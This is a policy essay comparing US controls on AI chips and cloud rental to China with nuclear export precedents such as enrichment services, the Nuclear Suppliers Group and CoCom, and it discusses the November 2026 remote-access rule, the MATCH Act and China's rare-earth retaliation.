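Network delays are less of an obstacle than ChinaTalk suggests when it says they probably stop Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, and the link to China carries little except the data at the start and the model at the end. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Noah Tan (2026), reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language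 models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

### Enrichment as a service

Nuclear suppliers have long sold the use of their equipment while keeping the equipment. An electricity company that needs reactor fuel can send natural uranium, as uranium hexafluoride, to an enrichment company and pay for enrichment, which is priced per separative work unit (SWU). Each kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent uranium-235 takes about 10 kilograms of natural uranium and 6 SWU. The enrichment company ships back the enriched uranium but keeps its centrifuges and does not share their design. IAEA inspectors can then follow the uranium through the fuel factory and the reactor.

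The customer has to trust a foreign supplier to keep delivering. The United Arab Emirates accepted that risk when it promised the United States in a 2009 agreement not to enrich uranium, and it buys its reactor fuel abroad. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion towards a French enrichment plant and took an indirect 10 per cent share in it, but after the 1979 revolution it never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich at home.

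Governments set up fuel banks to make such promises more believable. The IAEA keeps up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large reactor. A member state that is complying with its safeguards agreement can buy from this bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons. Russia holds a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. Countries do not have to give up enrichment to use the IAEA's bank, and none is known to have bought from it, so it is hard to tell whether the bank has changed any country's plans.

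Selling enrichment is fairly safe for the supplier because the contract fixes the enrichment level, so the supplier knows that the uranium can't be used in a bomb as delivered. A reactor also uses up its fuel, so the customer has to come back for more. The arrangement depends on the customer having no enrichment plant of its own. A large reactor takes about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 900 kilograms of uranium-235, or twelve significant quantities by the IAEA's reckoning. A state with hidden centrifuges could quickly enrich that fuel to weapons grade.

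A cloud company sells something much less specific. The customer decides what the chips will produce and keeps the result, which can be used indefinitely. The nuclear equivalent would be an enrichment company that let customers control its cascade for a month and keep whatever it produced. Cloud companies could look at what their customers are running, but according to Noah Tan they generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy.

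Selling access to a finished model is closer to selling reactor fuel. The developer keeps the weights, the customer gets only answers, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. A customer can still copy some of the model's capability by training its own model on a large number of those answers. Keeping the equipment therefore protects a supplier only if the supplier also controls what the equipment produces. For a company that rents out chips, that means at least knowing who the customer is and how much computing power it uses.

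### How much Chinese companies rent

Firm figures are available for two deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. A month later, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. A complete GB200 rack costs only $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, but the rent also covers the building, the electricity and the provider's profit.

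Noah Tan, who describes both deals, adds that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts.

ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese rental, about 1 million H100e with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, is much less certain. The two deals come to about 39,000 H100e, or less than 4 per cent of the 1 million. Most of the rest comes from clusters that Chinese companies are thought to use in Southeast Asia, above all one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk gave each project a range of possible sizes, added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rental. The four big American cloud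 companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Malaysian company could rent a Chinese customer remote access to chips that Nvidia could not ship to China.

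The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 keeps much of that position and controls the supply of chips instead. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip abroad needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

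A company's nationality depends on where it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, whichever office signs the contract. A company might avoid this by moving its headquarters, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects sellers and data centres to look for indirect Chinese ownership or control. The case of Megaspeed suggests that such ownership or control won't be easy to identify.

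The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing one cluster among neighbouring buildings. A change of use after export also requires a licence, so an operator that buys chips for local customers cannot later rent them to Chinese customers without one.

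Both of the known deals are far above the limit. The figures below treat all the chips as ordinary B200s.

| | INF Tech, Indonesia | Tencent, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,300 | 15,000 |
| H100e | 5,200 | 34,000 |
| TPP | 83 million | 540 million |
| Multiple of the threshold | 7 | 45 |
| Unlinked data centres needed to stay under it | 7 | 46 |

INF Tech could plausibly find seven small, unconnected providers. It would then have about 330 chips at each site, which is fine for running or adapting models but awkward for one large training run. If it joined the sites to train on all of them at once, they might count as linked data centres. Tencent would have a much harder time finding 46 such providers. But each provider sees only its own share, and the rule has no obvious way to add up what one customer rents from several of them.

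#### Services that already exist

Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This penalty is odd but practical, because American officials cannot simply switch off chips that are already in Japan and Indonesia, but a cloud company that can't buy the next generation will soon lose its customers. The rule also includes a statement on whether such rentals were legal in the past, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable.

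The rule requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", a large group of services that choose which videos or products to show people. ByteDance, one of the biggest renters, built its business on this software. The same chips can also train a language model, so a provider has to know what its customer is running to apply the exemption honestly, and most providers say they don't check.

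#### Five more countries, and the chip factories

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries and can add others to the list. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if monthly reports go to the government. INF Tech's Indonesian provider is therefore subject to both parts of the rule. Tencent's provider is subject only to the first part, because Japan is not one of the five countries, and can still buy chips freely for Japanese customers.

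The rule also covers chips that a Chinese company designs and has someone else make. Factories and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. Without this change, a company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia might have its own made in Taiwan, as Huawei did through Sophgo.

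The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has more at stake than most host countries. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing, more than a third of all approved investment (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026). The day after the bureau released the rule, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the sector, fell by as much as 19 per cent (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026).

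A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become choosier but had not left, and that projects without a clear way to comply might struggle to raise money. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one anonymous person's guess, but it fits his account that operators reserve electricity years ahead and set aside half of it for Chinese clients.

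The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should follow the rule and the ministry would inform all 117 approved projects (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A week before the rule took effect, he had said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips they use (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). When the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in late November, Malaysia told operators not to host them. One of the six, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor (Tan Ai Leng, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

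Cooperation has practical and political limits. Washington wants Malaysia to police the chip trade, but Johari told parliament that his officials lacked proper records of who was buying the chips, and asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept American conditions on where American companies send the chips they make in Malaysia, but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing and producing for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His remarks did not address renting to Chinese customers, but they suggest how far he is prepared to cooperate.

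The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. Selling uranium enrichment doesn't require such threats against third countries, because the companies do the enriching at home. American chip companies sold their chips abroad first, and the US government is now trying to regulate the computing services that others provide with them.

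### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule's licence requirement does not apply when Nvidia delivers chips to a data centre in Texas, because that delivery is not an export. A Chinese company can still try to rent computing power there. Noah Tan warned in May that restricting only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States. Information about such rentals is scarce. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because American agencies can more easily monitor what happens inside the United States.

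The Remote Access Security Act would close both routes. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department require a licence whenever a foreign person uses controlled technology over a network, and punish companies that provide access without one. Export controls would then cover the use of a chip as well as its delivery. The bill doesn't specify how much to restrict, so the department would still have to choose thresholds and exemptions.

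The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

### Should access have stayed open?

The main argument for restricting rental is consistency. If a chip is too dangerous to sell to Alibaba, it is hard to justify letting Alibaba rent it for five years. Rental also weakens Washington's bargaining position on chip sales, because a Chinese company that can rent a Blackwell in Johor has less reason to care whether it is allowed to buy an H200. And it helps Chinese developers compete with the American companies whose lead the controls are meant to protect.

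Ending these rentals could matter a good deal. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 2.8 million H100e including rented chips and 1.8 million without them. If American developers used all the other chips, their advantage in computing power would grow from about 6 times to 10 times. With effective computing power growing fourfold a year, that would lengthen China's delay from about 16 months to 20. Chip stocks are only a crude guide to the lead in models, and the calculation assumes that the rule stops all rental, which it won't.

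One counterargument is that any single renter gets only a small amount of computing power. Noah Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This seems to underestimate the cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and INF Tech's chips together are about two and a half times as fast. They could not train today's largest models in a reasonable time, but a skilled team could still do a lot with them.

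A better argument for allowing Chinese developers to rent computing power is that it may show the American government what they are working on. American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, whereas it learns nothing from a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre. But the known deals went through Japanese and Indonesian data centres, and Chinese companies apparently avoid American soil because of this surveillance. The argument therefore supports letting them rent from American companies under supervision much more than it supports leaving deals like these unrestricted.

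Rental also lets the United States cut off access later, because a provider can close an account in a minute, while nobody can recall a chip from Shenzhen. Noah Tan describes a cut-off as a step Washington can take only once, and one it might want to save for a moment when Chinese AI looks more threatening. By then, Chinese companies will already have moved their finished models to China. A cut-off would stop the next training run and take away the rented chips that serve users, but it would not take back those models. It also works only while Chinese companies still depend on renting, and Huawei is working to end that dependence.

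Checking customers takes data centres time and loses them business, and some may turn to Chinese chips to avoid the checks, although China currently has few to export. China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both sides backed down under a one-year truce. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

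Together, these arguments favour a rule that focuses on big clusters and leaves small customers alone. The November rule roughly does this, but its threshold of 330 B200s is low enough to cover many ordinary companies along with the few that could train a leading model. Case-by-case licensing could separate the two groups if the bureau has enough staff to read the applications.

### Controlling the model instead of the chip

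In June 2026 the government tried to control AI models directly. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The government reversed its decision within three weeks.

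The January 2025 framework would have restricted who could possess model weights. The June order went further and stopped people from using a model whose weights had never left Anthropic's possession. Taken literally, it also shut out many of the people who build such models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, though some of those people will have become citizens.

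The order cut off access everywhere at once, because the supplier had kept the equipment and sold only the output. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that this success is the problem, because hundreds of millions of people had come to rely on the service and governments abroad saw how suddenly it could disappear. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day for anyone to download, advertising it as free of borders, and they say the timing was not a coincidence. Z.ai cannot have built the model overnight, so at most the order affected the release date and the advertising.

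The worry about reliability is still valid, and the nuclear industry has faced it before. After the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in the 1970s, its customers needed years to finish their own plants. A company that loses faith in an American AI model can switch much faster, because it can download a Chinese one the same day if it has the chips to run it.

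## Supplier agreements by consensus and controls imposed by one state

Refusing a buyer achieves little if another country fills the order. Nuclear exporters dealt with this problem by agreeing on common rules. The United States has mostly dealt with it by applying its own rules to chips and machines that other countries make.

### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Both suppliers had understood that India would use the reactor and heavy water peacefully. The Nuclear Suppliers Group writes in an account of its history that the explosion showed a buyer could misuse peaceful technology. India had never joined the NPT, so the test broke no treaty obligation.

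NPT members had already formed a committee to decide which exports should require IAEA safeguards, and it published the first trigger list later that year. But France had not joined the treaty either and was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. In 1975 seven supplier governments, including France, the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, outside the treaty. This "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

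The governments published their guidelines in 1978. France and West Germany, which was selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, would not accept a ban on such sales, so the guidelines called only for restraint. The group then did not meet again until 1991. Soon afterward, following the discoveries in Iraq, members added the dual-use list. They also agreed to supply nuclear goods only to states that accept inspections of all their nuclear material, a condition the United States had wanted for years.

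The group has 48 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. It has no treaty, no inspectors and no power to punish a member, and it relies on a few shared practices:

- Guidelines: one set covers nuclear goods and the other covers dual-use goods. Members adopt both by consensus, as the IAEA's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains, so any government can block a change.
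- National licensing: each government writes the guidelines into its own law and decides for itself whether to approve a sale.
- Denial notices: a government that refuses a sale tells the others, so that the buyer cannot simply try the next country. For dual-use goods, a member should consult the government that refused before it approves essentially the same sale.
- Admission: a new member needs an invitation that every existing member supports, and it must accept both sets of guidelines, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

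Washington and Moscow cooperated because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Their tacit partnership, as Robichaud calls it in Asterisk, had already produced the NPT. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb, and Washington did not want an ally's bomb to drag it into a war. The United States offered protection to allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. India's test added urgency, and a year later the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow.

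The chip controls lack this shared interest. China does not want to stay behind the United States. The Dutch and Japanese governments share some American worries about China's military, but they gain less than the United States does from an American lead in AI and lose more in sales.

### What consensus could not do

In 2005 the United States agreed to resume nuclear trade with India, which it wanted as a partner in Asia and a customer for reactors. NSG rules barred this trade because India would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors, so Washington needed every member to accept an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms, but gave way in September 2008 under heavy American pressure, after India restated its voluntary pause on nuclear testing.

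According to GKToday's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the exemption let India import nuclear materials and technology for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards. India kept its weapons and stayed out of the NPT. The group, which had formed because of India's nuclear test, thus gave India most of the benefits of NPT membership. Supporters could point out that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection, but other states learned that the group could relax its rules for an important enough country.

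Consensus gave those small members little protection against a determined superpower, but it has given China an effective veto. India and Pakistan have both applied to join the group, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes their repeated rejection to the fact that neither has joined the NPT. China has pressed that objection hardest. It also has a strategic reason to keep India out, because India, once a member, could block Pakistan permanently.

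Members can also interpret the rules loosely. China joined in 2004 and later agreed to sell Pakistan new reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them. Other members disputed this but had no way to stop the sales.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

The United States can control foreign-made chips without a vote by other states. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The rule dates from 1959 but became a major instrument only in 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security widened it to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

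Suppose that Samsung wants to sell a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a South Korean factory to a Chinese designer of AI chips. The rule applies in four steps:

1. Origin: the stack never enters the United States and may contain no American parts, so the ordinary rules on American exports do not cover it.
2. Production: the factory uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Those machines are themselves products of American technology, so the rule can reach what the factory makes with them.
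3. Product: since December 2024 the controls have covered HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every stack then in production exceeded that limit.
4. Destination: the buyer is in China, so Samsung needs an American licence.

If Samsung ignored the rule, the bureau could fine it or stop American companies from supplying its factories with machines, parts and software. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives covered by the rule to Huawei.

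Under a separate test, American controls normally apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, but for some goods and destinations the limit is 10 per cent or zero.

The nearest nuclear parallel is a consent right. Countries that buy American nuclear fuel usually need US permission to reprocess or transfer it, even decades later, but they accept that condition in an agreement when they buy the fuel. South Korea's government signed no comparable agreement when Samsung bought its etching machines.

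A state's export controls also work on foreign companies only if those companies depend on technology it controls. South Korean chipmakers comply with American rules because they cannot easily run their factories without American equipment. If they could, the United States would have to persuade South Korea to cooperate, as it once had to persuade France to stop selling reprocessing plants.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

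American equipment makers lost sales in China after October 2022, while their foreign competitors could still fill many of the same orders. The US government therefore pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in September.

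Chinese fabs stocked up during the eleven months between the American and Dutch rules, which gave them clear warning and plenty of time. In the third quarter of 2023, China accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's machine sales. The delay does not explain all of those sales. Some were of older models that no government planned to restrict, and some filled backlogged orders after other customers postponed deliveries.

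In October 2023 the United States extended its own authority to two of ASML's older immersion models when bound for advanced Chinese fabs. It set the limit in the content test to zero, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under US authority. The Dutch government took over licensing those models in September 2024. When Washington issued further equipment controls that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan from the new foreign direct product rules, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan.

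These arrangements have kept most of the important machines under control, but national rules still differ. For example, ASML's Dutch engineers can often keep servicing machines in Chinese fabs where American colleagues would need a licence. The January 2023 understanding was never made public, so outsiders cannot check what each side promised.

#### Why they did not use the Wassenaar Arrangement

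The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology, was in principle already a suitable forum. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They agree on control lists by consensus and make their own licensing decisions, much as nuclear suppliers do.

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has blocked most proposals for new controls there since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even before then, the group would have been poorly suited to the chip controls, because its members agreed in its founding document not to target any state or group of states. Like-minded governments have instead written similar national controls outside it. In September 2024, for example, the United States added controls on quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for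 exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules.

That approach rewards governments for agreeing. It is slower than an American order, but it gives them a reason to keep the controls in place.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may replace this bargaining with a deadline. According to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), members introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. The substitute text for that committee meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the procedure:

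- Within 90 days, American agencies would identify "key chokepoint" machines and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. One consideration is whether China already makes a comparable machine in large numbers.
- Allied suppliers would have 240 days to stop sales of those machines to China, restrict all other covered equipment for the listed fabs, and require licences for servicing. The Commerce Department could extend the deadline once, by 60 days.
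- If an ally missed the deadline, the department would apply American controls to that country's machines.
- It could lift those controls after the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to bring them back within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.
- The law would expire after five years.

The foreign products covered by the law include anything with any controlled American content and anything containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Since nearly every modern machine contains such chips, a supplier could hardly avoid the law by removing American parts from its products.

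According to a summary from Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), a sponsor of the Senate version, allies would have only 150 days, and all fabs of the Chinese companies CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC would lose foreign equipment, servicing and support. Press reports still gave the 150-day figure in November.

The bill also has a commercial purpose, as it forbids the department to use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries. Without that protection, if the United States banned American companies from servicing a Chinese fab, a Japanese competitor might win the contract.

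#### Allied objections

The Dutch object mainly to who makes the decision. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Dutch MPs wrote to Congress, warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

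Other Europeans have also objected. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten made the remark while standing beside President Macron in Paris. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls together. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, quoted both men in its case against the bill, which suggests that Beijing sees the quarrel as an opportunity.

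ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but three of the five companies that Ricketts names were already due to receive China's first domestically made immersion machines. However, a ban on servicing could hurt Chinese output well before those machines are available in large numbers.

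In July congressional leaders moved the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act towards the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December seemed to clear the way. But *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego then said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait. It also reports that Sjoerdsma was flying to Washington to lobby against the bill, and names the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as exposed to it.

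### Retaliation from the refused buyer

Nuclear suppliers seldom had to fear retaliation from the states they refused. Libya and North Korea could not shut down a French or American industry by withholding exports. Oil was a partial exception, because France wanted secure supplies from Iraq when it agreed in the mid-1970s to sell the reactor that Israel later bombed.

China can do far more. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines over 90 per cent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also dominates supplies of several metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

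| Announced | Chinese restriction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| April 2025 | Case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

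The details of the December 2024 ban come from *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), published by Global Times, another state outlet. The October 2025 measures copied the American approach by covering products made outside China. They were also the most effective, because they followed the American rule on subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies within two weeks and helped persuade Washington to suspend that rule for a year.

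This is good evidence that China can retaliate strongly enough to make the United States drop a control, although tariffs were part of the same dispute. It is not evidence that every new chip control brings retaliation. China imposed the April 2025 licences in response to American tariffs, not chip rules. The ban on gallium and the other metals did come a day after Washington restricted HBM. But in November 2026 Beijing objected to the new remote-access rule and still extended the pause on the metals ban eight days after the rule was published.

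The short extensions preserve the threat of new controls at little cost to Chinese exporters. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) notes that Beijing was negotiating a broader trade deal with Washington at the time. An American official weighing a tighter chip rule in December 2026 had to consider what might happen to magnet supplies in January.

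Allies may be harmed by a decision they did not make. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, citing serious management failures. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package simple chips for cars, and European carmakers warned of shortages within weeks. The Dutch suspended their order in November. China then broadened its powers in April 2026 with regulations that, according to People's Daily, allow countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries. The United States could therefore penalize ASML for servicing a Chinese fab, and China could penalize it for refusing.

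### Is CoCom the better precedent?

The chip controls resemble an older system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), more closely than they resemble the NSG. The United States and its allies used CoCom to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each government issued its own licences.

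CoCom targeted a great power that already had nuclear weapons and a large industry. The allies wanted to keep it behind, and many of the goods they withheld, such as computers and machine tools, were sold to ordinary customers elsewhere. In the 1980s CoCom limited computers by "processing data rate", a precursor to today's total processing performance (TPP). It had to raise such limits repeatedly as office computers caught up with once-exceptional machines.

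#### Quarrels among allies

CoCom also worked by consensus, but the members disagreed about how much trade to give up. During the Korean War they restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. British exporters disliked the extra restrictions, and in 1957 Britain dropped them without waiting for American agreement. Most other members soon did the same.

The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is the 1982 dispute over a pipeline built to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for it. The administration extended American controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American designs under licence. The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to honour the contracts. The administration lifted the sanctions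 in November.

The United States has more leverage over ASML than it had over the European turbine companies, because ASML needs American components, including the light source, for every new EUV machine. Several of the turbine companies could keep manufacturing with designs they already had. But allied governments can still refuse to help with inspections and customs checks, or delay every licence.

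#### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. The export papers described the machines as simpler models that CoCom allowed. An employee of the trading company involved reported the deal to CoCom in 1985, and it became public in 1987.

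American officials said that the machines had helped Soviet submarines become quieter and harder to track. Some analysts doubted how much the machines had helped, because the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. The political reaction was severe. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, two of Toshiba's top executives resigned, and the United States barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from its market for three years. Japan raised its penalties and hired more export officials.

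The case has two lessons for chip controls. First, equipment can be more valuable than finished goods, because a milling machine keeps making propellers for years, just as a DUV machine keeps making chips. Second, an agreed control list has little effect if a member government does not check what its companies ship. Japan strengthened its checks only after the United States threatened Japanese access to the American market.

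#### Where the comparison fails

CoCom lasted 44 years partly because its members gave up little trade, as the Soviet bloc bought only a few per cent of Western exports. Western Europe also had Soviet armies nearby. American aid gave Washington further influence, since a 1951 law allowed it to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc. By contrast, China is one of the world's largest markets, and the Netherlands does not fear a Chinese invasion.

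The results also do not settle whether such a system works. Soviet engineers copied IBM mainframes and remained years behind in computing, but the Soviet planning system probably did at least as much damage as the embargo. Chinese chip companies face more domestic competition than their Soviet counterparts did and have much better access to foreign expertise.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | CoCom | American chip controls |
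|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nearly four years from India's test to published guidelines | Slow list reviews, with exceptions for individual sales | Some rules within days, but allied controls took months |
| Coverage | Most nuclear exporters, including Russia and China | Western suppliers | Foreign goods too, if they depend on American technology |
| Legitimacy | Members agree, and most belong to the NPT | Members agree on a shared enemy | One government decides, sometimes with allied consent |
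| Cost to suppliers | Usually a few lost contracts | A small share of exports | Billions of dollars a year for some companies |
| Retaliation | Rare | Limited | Rare earths, metals and access to the Chinese market |

CoCom is the better precedent for the aim of the chip controls and for the trouble they cause among allies. The NSG is a more useful precedent when the buyer is a small hostile state, because Russia or China might have a reason to join the controls. Neither supports the idea that one supplier can dictate controls to the others for decades.

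Acting alone also weakens the leverage it depends on. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, a French manufacturer advertised satellites without controlled American parts and launched them on Chinese rockets. American chipmaking machines would be much harder to replace, but each new extraterritorial rule gives chipmakers and their governments another reason to try.

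### What states get for accepting limits

Nuclear suppliers could offer something in return for restraint. The NPT promises its members cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, and the fuel agreements described earlier let them generate nuclear power without building an enrichment plant. Some governments wanted a bomb for security, which American protection offered them. In 1976, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States made clear that the purchase would put their wider relationship at risk.

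These promises were not always kept. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic and security assistance, as Robichaud notes in Asterisk. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as part of that bargain but later invaded, which governments considering a similar exchange will remember.

The main American offer today is licensed access to chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, allowing each company computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The United States could strike similar bargains using the licences that Malaysia and four other countries have needed since November 2026, offering faster approval to governments that keep good records of their data centres.

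This offer is valuable to a country that wants data centres but has no chip industry. As with reactor fuel, the buyer has to keep buying. But it gives up much less than a state that renounces nuclear weapons. The buyer agrees to screen customers and guard the chips, and can still develop the most capable AI it can afford.

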